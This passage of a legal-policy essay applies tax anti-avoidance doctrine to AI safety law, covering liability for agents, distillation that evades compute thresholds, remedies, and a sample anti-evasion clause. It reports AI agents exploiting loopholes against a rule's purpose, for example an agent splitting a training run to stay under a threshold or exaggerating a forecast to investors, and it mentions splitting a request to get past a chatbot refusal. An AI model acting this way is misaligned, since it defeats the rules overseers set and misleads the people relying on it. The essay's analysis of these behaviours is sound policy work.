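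The same problem could arise with an AI safeguard. Suppose a developer tells its scheduling agent to keep costs down, and the agent splits one training run between two sister companies. A court could treat the two halves as one run under SB 53, for the same reasons it could if a lawyer had thought of the split.

### The user, the deployer and the developer

Liu and colleagues begin their paper with the philosopher Mengzi's example of a man who stabs someone and says, "It was not I; it was the weapon." The excuse is a little better when an AI system found the loophole, but somebody still gave the system a goal and kept the benefit.

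In a tax case that is usually enough to decide who pays. The importer owes the $1 million because its taxable income was higher than it reported, and the court does not have to find it blameworthy. Penalties normally require more. Gray Reed's *Tax Court Ruling Could Impact AI Software Tax Reporting* (2025), a law firm's note, describes a company that relied on software to report large cash payments. The software did not file all the reports, and the Internal Revenue Service assessed $118,140 in penalties. The law allows a heavier penalty for "intentional disregard", which generally covers someone who knew or should have known of a duty and chose to ignore it. A similar standard would suit the finance director, who did not design the trades but had good reason to ask about an unexplained saving of $1 million.

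It is harder to hold the user liable for everything an agent does. An employer is normally liable for an employee's wrongs, but that rule assumes the employee is capable of committing a wrong. *Superintelligence and Law* (Kolt, 2026) describes a founder who gives a team of AI agents initial instructions and then leaves them to work without oversight. If one of them breaks a website's terms or exaggerates a forecast to investors, it is unclear whether the founder is liable, because the agent has no legal personality and the founder did not choose the act.

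The deployer is the business that offers the agent to users and sets its standing instructions. If an accounting firm sells the importer a tax-planning agent, the firm is in much the same position as any other adviser. Siva warns that practitioners who rely on AI to structure transactions risk the penalties for promoting abusive schemes. The case against the firm would be stronger if it charged a share of the tax saved or offered the same trades to fifty clients.

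The developer trained the underlying model and is the only one of the three who can change it. But it did not choose the importer's goal, and it may have no way of knowing about the trades. Holding it liable for every loophole the model finds would make it responsible for the tax affairs of millions of people it does not know. The developer bears more responsibility if it trained the model to maximise results in real businesses without checking how the model achieved them, the practice that Liu and colleagues warn against.

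A court could therefore take back the benefit from whoever received it and reserve penalties for people and companies that knew about the scheme or should have known. If ignorance were always a defense, companies would have a reason not to read what their AI agents propose.

### Agents that follow a law's purpose

Another approach is to build agents that refuse such plans. *Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) proposes designing AI agents to obey the law. *The Law-Following AI Framework* (2025) restates the proposal as a requirement that an agent reject illegal actions even when they would serve the person it works for. The law on human agents assumes that they have their own duty to obey the law, which stops an employer from profiting by delegating wrongdoing to them. If an AI agent has no such duty, an employer could profit by delegating the wrongdoing to it instead.

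An agent that obeys the law but reads it literally can still use loopholes, because it will see nothing illegal in them. Kolt, Caputo and colleagues (2026), in *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI*, say that designers must choose, among other things, whether an agent follows the text alone or also considers the law's purpose. They think current systems cannot yet consider purpose reliably, but they expect improvement.

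Even a very capable agent would have difficulty judging a loophole, because judges disagree about when purpose can override text. An agent built to follow Judge Murphy in *Liberty Global* would have refused to help with Project Soy, but one built to follow Judge Eid might have gone ahead. A cautious agent would also refuse some lawful planning, such as the Benensons' use of two tax breaks in *Summa Holdings*, and its user would lose money that a court would have let them keep.

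A more modest design would have the agent stop and ask when a step seems only to change how a rule applies. The importer's agent would tell the finance director that the trades have no business purpose and that a court may disregard them. A person would then decide and could be held responsible. But the agent should not be the only check, because Qwen missed most of its own loopholes when the researchers asked it to look for them. A separate reviewer, human or AI, with no stake in the score would probably do better.

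None of the defences that Liu and colleagues tried rewarded the model for respecting a rule's purpose, so their results do not show that training with such a reward would fail. But somebody would have to judge which plans respected the purpose, and that judge could make mistakes that the model learns to exploit.

### Search at machine speed

More than seven years passed between Liberty Global's sale of its Telenet stake and the appeal court's ruling. In SocioHack, a fairly small model found most of the historical loopholes in a set of rules within sixty attempts. If companies can search this quickly, they may move on to another scheme long before a court rules on the first.

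The number of schemes could be a problem as well as speed. In defending Canada's general anti-avoidance rule in *Deans Knight*, Justice Rowe assumed that it would affect few transactions. Elaborate avoidance has been rare among small businesses because the advice costs more than the tax it would save. If an AI system can provide that advice for a few dollars, tax authorities and courts could face thousands of different schemes and would have to examine the steps, purpose and substance of each.

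In response, governments can run the same search first. *Shelter Check*, by Blair-Stanek and colleagues in Tax Notes (2022), proposed that Congress, the tax authority and judges test a draft statute, regulation or opinion against existing law before issuing it, and change the draft if they find a serious loophole. The researchers warned that if large accounting or law firms built the tool first, it could cause "a huge, silent hit to the treasury". They have since shared all 36 of their test schemes with researchers at the Internal Revenue Service but published only five.

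SocioHack partly supports this reply. Its plans anticipated more than half of the amendments, many of which regulators had made only after people exploited the gap. A search before enactment could have prevented some of that exploitation, but it would have missed the gaps behind nearly 40% of the amendments. A stronger model would presumably miss fewer.

Sorting real loopholes from false ones takes experts. Blair-Stanek and colleagues needed at least nine hours of expert time to write out and verify each of their schemes, and many of these experts charge more than $1,000 an hour. At that rate, examining 65 suspected loopholes in one set of rules would take 585 hours and cost over half a million dollars. That is a lot for a small agency but little for a national tax law, where a single scheme such as Project Soy can involve far more money.

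A company has to find only one gap that works, while the government has to find all the important ones. But the government can take its time before a law comes into force, fix any gaps it finds, and add a general rule that does not depend on foreseeing each scheme. On balance, the speed argument is strongest against laws that nobody tests or updates, and against safety rules, where a court cannot undo the harm afterwards.

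Finding a gap also does not mean that a legislature will close it, as New York's removal of its distillation clause shows.

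## Drafting an anti-evasion rule for AI safeguards

A legislature that wants to stop people from evading AI safeguards while obeying the letter of the rules must decide in advance much of what judges in tax cases settled after the fact. Many countries have written general anti-avoidance rules for tax, and a United Nations drafting guide (2023) compares their choices clause by clause. Most of those choices suit AI safeguards fairly well, but the tax remedy does not.

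### A purpose that a judge can use

A general anti-evasion rule applies when someone defeats a law's purpose, so judges must be able to find that purpose. The United Nations guide warns about countries whose courts read tax statutes literally. Such courts consider that a transaction that fits a provision's words cannot be contrary to the provision, so the general rule never applies. The longer of the guide's two sample clauses therefore has judges consult official explanatory material as well as the wording. An American AI statute would need something similar, because outside tax law American courts normally consider only the text.

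Stating what each threshold is for is more useful than stating that the law exists "to make AI safe", which would hardly help. The United Nations gives the example of a wash-sale rule, which disallows a loss for tax purposes if the seller buys the same investment back within a set number of days. Someone who waits one day longer has arguably done what the rule encourages, and applying a general anti-evasion rule to them would remove the certainty that the exact number was meant to provide.

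Legislators who put a compute threshold in an AI statute should state whether it is meant to guarantee that smaller developers are left alone or is only a rough measure of danger, so that judges don't have to guess.

### Whom the rule binds

A general anti-evasion clause cannot impose a duty on someone the statute doesn't cover at all, so the drafter has to name the people who might otherwise fall outside it, such as affiliates, partners and resellers. H.R. 8283, the House bill on distillation, does some of this. According to *AI Distillation Attacks* (2026), a memo from the think tank IAPS, the committee's version would require officials to identify both the laboratories and the businesses that run fraudulent account networks for them.

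A legislature can also deem an event to have happened, although judges may not invent one, as the Second Circuit said in *Grove*. IAPS wants Congress to deem every entity identified under the bill to have taken part in significant trade secret theft, which would help bring those entities under a 2022 sanctions law. This isn't good drafting, because a company could face sanctions for theft although nobody had shown that it took a secret. Congress could get the same result more honestly by extending the sanctions to fraudulent access.

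The drafter must then choose between specific clauses and a general one. The United Nations guide treats the general rule as a last resort, for use only after every other provision has failed to stop the scheme. Taxpayers often argue that a transaction that passes every specific rule cannot be abusive, but the guide points out that this would leave a general rule with no use. However, nobody could rely on a specific rule if the general one always prevailed.

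This suggests that an AI rule should have both specific clauses and a general one. Lawmakers already know about teacher models that a developer never releases, training runs split between sister companies, and answers bought through resellers. A specific clause on each would give clear warning, and the general clause would cover methods of evasion that nobody has thought of yet.

### Adding the pieces together

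An aggregation rule needs to define which pieces belong together. British judges required that the later steps be practically certain when the first one took place, a test the United Nations considers very narrow. Its own definition covers transactions with any direct or indirect connection, whether or not anyone could enforce the plan in court. A later step can also bring an earlier one within the definition.

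That is too broad for AI without a limit, because nearly every model shares data, code or staff with its developer's previous one. A better test would be whether one piece of work supplied the weights, the training material or a stage of training for the model in question. Two halves of one training run would meet this test, but two models would not meet it merely because they came from the same team.

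The drafter also has to decide which quantities count towards a threshold. Casper and colleagues recommend separate thresholds for computation and spending, with either one enough to trigger the duties. Machine-written training material is cheap but takes a lot of computation to produce, while human-written material is expensive and takes almost none, so a developer near one limit can shift towards the other kind. The first definition in New York's original RAISE Act required both of its thresholds to be met, so a developer could escape that definition by staying below either one.

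### Reasons and proof

Most avoidance schemes also have another purpose, so a rule limited to arrangements whose sole purpose is avoidance would cover very few of them. The choice is therefore between "the main purpose" and "one of the main purposes". Suppose a developer stops a training run early, and avoiding a safety report accounts for 40% of its reasons, saving chips for 30% and launching sooner for 30%. On the United Nations' reading, avoidance is the main purpose even though it accounts for less than half. If the three reasons had equal weight, avoidance would be one of the main purposes but not the main purpose.

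The second wording is easier to apply, but it covers many ordinary decisions. Most AI developers will consider regulation when they plan a model, just as most companies consider tax when they plan a deal. A drafter who chooses this wording must therefore add a condition about what the arrangement achieved.

The United Nations would make the taxpayer prove an innocent purpose, because the taxpayer usually has the evidence. South Africa goes further and presumes that avoidance was the main purpose until the taxpayer proves otherwise. A developer likewise knows why it chose a training method, while a regulator can test what the finished model does. It makes sense to divide the burden of proof the same way, with the regulator proving the result and the developer explaining its reasons.

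The developer also needs to know the case against it. According to International Tax Review's *Is the disclosure ruling in Birchcliff a ray of light*, the Tax Court of Canada has ruled that the tax authority must tell taxpayers how they abused specific provisions. An AI regulator should likewise have to name the duty it thinks the developer avoided and explain how.

### Safe harbours

A safe harbour is a defined category of conduct that a rule expressly exempts. It can be written as a list, though the United Nations warns that a list implies that everything missing from it is forbidden. Some countries instead apply their rule to transactions carried out in an "abnormal" manner. But a scheme becomes normal once enough people copy it, and a harmless new idea counts as abnormal. This problem would be worse in AI, where an unusual training method may become standard practice within a year.

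American taxpayers have long asked for an "angel list" of transactions safe from the economic substance doctrine. No such list exists, according to *Codified Economic Substance*, a note by the accounting firm Crowe. Officials might refuse because advisers would design schemes to resemble the listed transactions. A safe harbour for AI should therefore depend on what the work produces as well as what people call it.

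Three kinds of work need protection:

- Ordinary distillation. Some developers even sell it to their customers as a service. The White House memorandum on Chinese distillation accepted that the technique has legitimate uses, as IAPS notes. The protection could end where the student has the dangerous abilities that brought its teacher under the law.
- Research and evaluation. An outside evaluator may send a model thousands of coordinated prompts, which looks much like a distillation campaign. The difference is that the evaluator reports the answers and does not train a competitor on them.
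- Work that only makes a model safer. Casper and colleagues would leave this out of the compute count, so that developers don't save operations by testing less. Their examples include removing child abuse images from training data and teaching a model to refuse criminal requests. Since companies could describe almost any improvement as safety work, they would require a written justification that auditors can check.

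### Why the remedy is harder than in tax

In the paper-loss scheme described earlier, a tax authority would strike out the loss and bill the company $1 million. But even in tax, ignoring a transaction doesn't always work. The United Nations describes an owner who transfers property to a relative in a way that wrongly escapes tax on its gain in value. If officials ignore the transfer, the owner still has the property for tax purposes and owes nothing, so they may need to treat the transfer as a sale at the market price.

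The same difficulty arises with AI. If two companies divide a training run between them, a court can ignore the division and apply the law to the whole run. But if a court ignores the distillation of a student model from a teacher model, there is no student left to regulate. There is also no sum to recompute, so a drafter has to choose among three other remedies.

The mildest remedy is to impose the duty that the developer avoided, for example by ordering it to test the model and publish the report. This does little harm if the regulator is wrong. But a report published a year after release comes too late to affect the decision to release the model.

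A regulator could instead stop the deployment. That works for a model on the developer's servers, but not for one whose weights thousands of people have downloaded. It also hurts customers who did nothing wrong, such as a hospital that built its records system on the model. Britain's *Finance Act 2013* gives anyone affected by a final adjustment twelve months to claim a matching correction to their own tax. An AI law could likewise give customers time to move to another model, unless the danger was immediate.

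In a distillation case, an order might require the company to delete the student model. There is a precedent in consumer law from 2021, when the Federal Trade Commission made Everalbum, a photo storage company that had misled customers about its use of facial recognition, delete the facial recognition models it had built with their photos. Such an order would be useless against a laboratory that American courts cannot reach.

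### What a penalty is a percentage of

The third remedy is punishment, which is again easier to set in tax law because the penalty can be a share of the tax. American law adds 20%, or 40% if the taxpayer did not disclose the transaction, as Tax Controversy 360's *IRS Changes Position on Approval for Assertion of Codified Economic Substance Doctrine* (2022) explains. Liability is strict, so a lawyer's approval of the scheme is no defence. The penalty under Britain's general rule is 60%. Canada introduced a 25% penalty in 2024, which taxpayers can avoid by disclosing the transaction.

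These rates deter less than they seem to. Suppose a company saves $1 million if its scheme survives, and otherwise pays the tax plus a penalty. With a 60% penalty, it comes out ahead on average unless its chance of losing is above 62.5%, the point where the expected saving equals the expected penalty. The same calculation for the other rates, leaving out interest and fees, gives:

| Penalty | Amount on $1 million of tax | Scheme pays on average if the chance of losing is below |
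|---|---|---|
| US, disclosed (20%) | $200,000 | 83% |
| Canada, undisclosed (25%) | $250,000 | 80% |
| US, undisclosed (40%) | $400,000 | 71% |
| Britain (60%) | $600,000 | 62.5% |

The chance of losing includes the chance that nobody notices, so even a weak scheme can be worth trying.

A developer that avoids a safety report saves only the cost of testing the model and writing the report. Suppose that cost is $2 million and the model earns $200 million before the regulator notices. A British-style penalty of 60% of the saving would be $1.2 million, or 0.6% of the revenue. A fine based on the model's revenue, or one that grows with each day of delay, would suit AI better.

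Very heavy penalties can make officials reluctant to apply a rule. After Congress attached a strict liability penalty to the economic substance doctrine, the IRS required examiners to get a senior executive's approval before using the doctrine, and for years examiners rarely used it. The agency relaxed that requirement in 2022. A lower penalty may deter more evasion if officials are more willing to impose it.

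### Fair notice and criminal law

The harsher the punishment for breaking a rule, the clearer the rule must be. In *McBoyle v. United States* (1931), the U.S. Supreme Court overturned the conviction of a man who had taken a stolen aeroplane from Illinois to Oklahoma. The statute covered stolen cars, motorcycles and "any other self-propelled vehicle not designed for running on rails". An aeroplane arguably fits those words, and the purpose of the law plainly covers it. But Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes thought that ordinary people would take "vehicle" to mean something that moves on land, and that they deserve fair warning before the state punishes them. Four years later, in a tax case, the same court looked past the wording of the statute and held that Mrs Gregory owed the tax.

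A regulator must also give fair notice of what a rule forbids before it fines anyone for breaking it. In *FCC v. Fox Television Stations* (2012), the US Supreme Court set aside sanctions against broadcasters, including fines of about $1.24 million against ABC and its stations, because the regulator had adopted a stricter reading of its indecency rule after the programmes aired.

This suggests a tiered rule for AI. A broad standard can decide whether a developer must file reports from now on, because a developer loses little by having to comply late. A fine for past failures to report should require proof that the developer knew it was avoiding the duty. That requirement also makes the rule fairer, since someone who deliberately avoids a duty already knows it exists. Prison should depend on exact wording, as it does for structuring, where the statute names the bank reports that a customer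 may not evade. A drafter might limit prison to cases of concealment, such as false records of a training run.

### Rulings, panels and disclosure

An honest developer would want to know whether the rule prohibits its plan before spending $50 million on training. Tax authorities can answer such questions through advance rulings, which state how the law applies to a plan and bind the authority if the taxpayer described the plan fully. Canada's tax authority will rule on whether its general anti-avoidance rule applies, but the IRS has long refused to do the same for the economic substance doctrine, and Britain has no formal clearance procedure for its general anti-abuse rule.

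A ruling would be easier to give for AI than for tax in one respect, because far fewer companies train models near the threshold. But the regulator would have to rule within weeks, and it would need secure systems to protect the company's plan and engineers who understand it.

Britain relies on an advisory panel instead. HMRC (2018) describes the panel's members as completely independent of the tax authority. Under the *Finance Act 2013*, a court must consider the panel's opinion and the guidance the panel had approved when the taxpayer acted, but the court decides the case. Under the Act, it is also a sign that an arrangement is not abusive if it follows an established practice that HMRC had accepted. An AI panel could advise on whether developers would normally use a training method for its own sake. Independent members might be hard to find, since many of the people who know the answer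 work for the companies concerned.

Neither tool helps with someone who never asks. Since 2004, Britain's rules on the Disclosure of Tax Avoidance Schemes (DOTAS) have required promoters to report schemes with certain hallmarks, such as a duty of confidentiality or an unusually high fee. HMRC gives each scheme a number, which its users must put on their tax returns. A 2018 EU directive, DAC6, places a similar duty on advisers to cross-border arrangements.

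A comparable rule for AI could require developers to notify the regulator confidentially when a model below the compute threshold was distilled from one above it, or when related companies split a training run. The regulator would then learn of cases that the threshold alone would miss. A notice should not count as an admission of evasion, because many of these projects will be innocent.

Disclosure also helps when courts are slow. Liberty Global sold its Telenet stake a few weeks before OpenAI announced GPT-2, and the appeal court ruled more than seven years later. If a case about an AI model took that long, nobody would still be using the model. Britain has partly dealt with this problem in tax. Since 2014, HMRC has been able to demand the disputed tax from users of a disclosed scheme before any court decides. An AI regulator could likewise require the safety report first and argue about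 the duty later. But it would need a quicker hearing before it stopped a deployment, because wrongly stopping one could ruin a company.

### Whether general rules deter

Cowx and Kerr (2024), in *The General Anti-Avoidance Rule*, provide the broadest evidence from tax. They studied companies in countries that introduced or strengthened a general anti-avoidance rule. They used a stacked difference-in-differences design, which compares the change among companies under each new rule with the change over the same years among companies elsewhere, then combines the results. Avoidance fell significantly among both domestic companies and multinationals. It fell most among companies that had previously avoided the most tax, and where the taxpayer had the burden of proof.

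That pattern is encouraging, because a rule that only frightened cautious companies would have affected the least aggressive ones most. It also somewhat supports putting part of the burden on the developer. But the drop in avoidance does not show how much of the abandoned planning was lawful.

China's general anti-avoidance rule took effect on 1 January 2008. Leung, Richardson and Taylor (2019), in *The effect of the general anti-avoidance rule on corporate tax avoidance*, followed 517 Chinese companies from 2006 to 2010 and found less avoidance after the change. Having a large international auditor or directors with tax expertise also made less difference, as though the rule had partly replaced their influence. However, China replaced much of its company tax law at the same time. Leung and colleagues attribute the fall to the new legislation as a whole, so the general rule may have contributed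 only a small part of it.

Compulsory disclosure seems to work where the penalties for not disclosing are high. *Third-party reporting and cross-border tax planning* (2024) studied DAC6, the EU's disclosure rules for cross-border tax arrangements, with a difference-in-differences design. Affected multinationals shifted less income between countries and reported higher effective tax rates. Income shifting fell more in countries with higher penalties and in those that had not extended lawyers' professional privilege to exempt advisers from reporting.

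*So close and yet so far*, a working paper on cross-border bank deposits, found that these deposits fell in EU countries with large penalties for misreporting, while some wealth moved to places with looser requirements for advisers. In countries that offer citizenship or residence in return for investment, cross-border deposits rose by $14 billion in the short term. AI developers might respond similarly to a strict rule in one country. They would escape it less easily if it applied to any company selling its model there, as the EU's AI Act does in the EU.

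All this evidence concerns tax, where researchers can compare a company's payments with its profits. No similar measure exists for safety duties that a developer has avoided, so a legislature would find it hard to tell whether its rule was working.

### An illustrative clause

The clause below is the author's illustration and is not taken from any statute or bill. It belongs to an imaginary act with three duties. Developers must test and report on a model trained with more than 10^26 operations before releasing it. Nobody may use a false identity to get access to a model after its provider has refused them. Nobody may use a model to prepare one of a short list of grave crimes.

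1. The threshold of 10^26 operations is a measure of a model's likely ability to cause severe harm. It is not a promise that every smaller model is exempt.
2. Steps count as one if one person controls them, or several people take them under a shared plan, and each contributes to the same model, access or crime.
3. A duty applies to a person despite any steps taken to avoid it if avoiding it was one of their main purposes, judged from the facts, and the person still has substantially the capability or access that the duty concerns.
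4. Paragraph 3 does not apply to a method that the person would have used without the duty, to research, evaluation or distillation that does not lead to the release of a model with that capability, or to steps that the regulator approved in advance on full facts.
5. The regulator must name the duty and prove that the capability or access remained. The person must prove what the steps were for.
6. The regulator may order the person to perform the duty within thirty days. It may suspend a model only to prevent severe harm, and a court must review the suspension within fourteen days. It may fine only a person who knew that the steps would avoid the duty and did not disclose them beforehand, and it must then prove the purpose as well.

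In the earlier example, a company sells a student model almost as good as its unreleased teacher. If the training plan repeatedly mentions the threshold, the company must test and report on the student unless it can show that it would have made the student anyway. A dated business plan for a cheaper model would be good evidence of that.

In a distillation case, a provider bans a laboratory, which then orders two million answers from a reseller. The reseller opens accounts under false names on the laboratory's behalf, so the laboratory never gives a false name itself. Under paragraph 2, ordering the answers and opening the accounts are one course of conduct, so the ban on false identities applies to the laboratory too. If the laboratory is abroad, the regulator may be able to do little more than publish the finding.

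The clause should not cover a vaccine researcher who splits an experiment into twelve questions to get past a chatbot's refusal to help with the whole. She uses her own account and is not preparing a crime. A filter's refusal is not a duty under the act, so she has not avoided one. The provider may still close her account for breaking its terms.

Finally, suppose the scheduling agent splits a training run between two sister companies, and no one asked for the split or noticed it. Paragraph 2 adds the halves together because one parent controls both companies, so a run of 1.8×10^26 operations is above the threshold however the agent divides it. The regulator need not consider the agent's intent, but it cannot fine anyone unless a person knew about the split and what it would avoid.

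### Where the clause could fail

The clause will probably be too broad for small companies once training methods improve. Suppose a start-up stops at 9×10^25 operations because it cannot afford the tests, and by then a model of that size is as capable as those the legislature meant to regulate. Paragraph 3 applies because the start-up wanted to avoid the duty and its model has the capability. Yet publishing a threshold encourages developers to stay below it, and the start-up did so by training a smaller model than it could have. Removing the second sentence of paragraph 1 would protect the start-up better, but would also give the developer with the unreleased teacher a strong argument.

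The clause does not cover a danger that nobody planned. It leaves out a developer with a better training method, and a company that builds on another laboratory's openly published model without a joint plan between the two. Covering them would require changing the threshold or testing capability directly.

Enforcement may be the weakest part of the clause. The regulator has to prove that a model has "substantially" the same capability, and experts will disagree about which tests show that. It also has to discover that the model exists, when developers below the threshold normally file nothing. Without compulsory notices, skilled staff and the power to demand training records, the clause would mostly affect companies careful enough to ask for a ruling.
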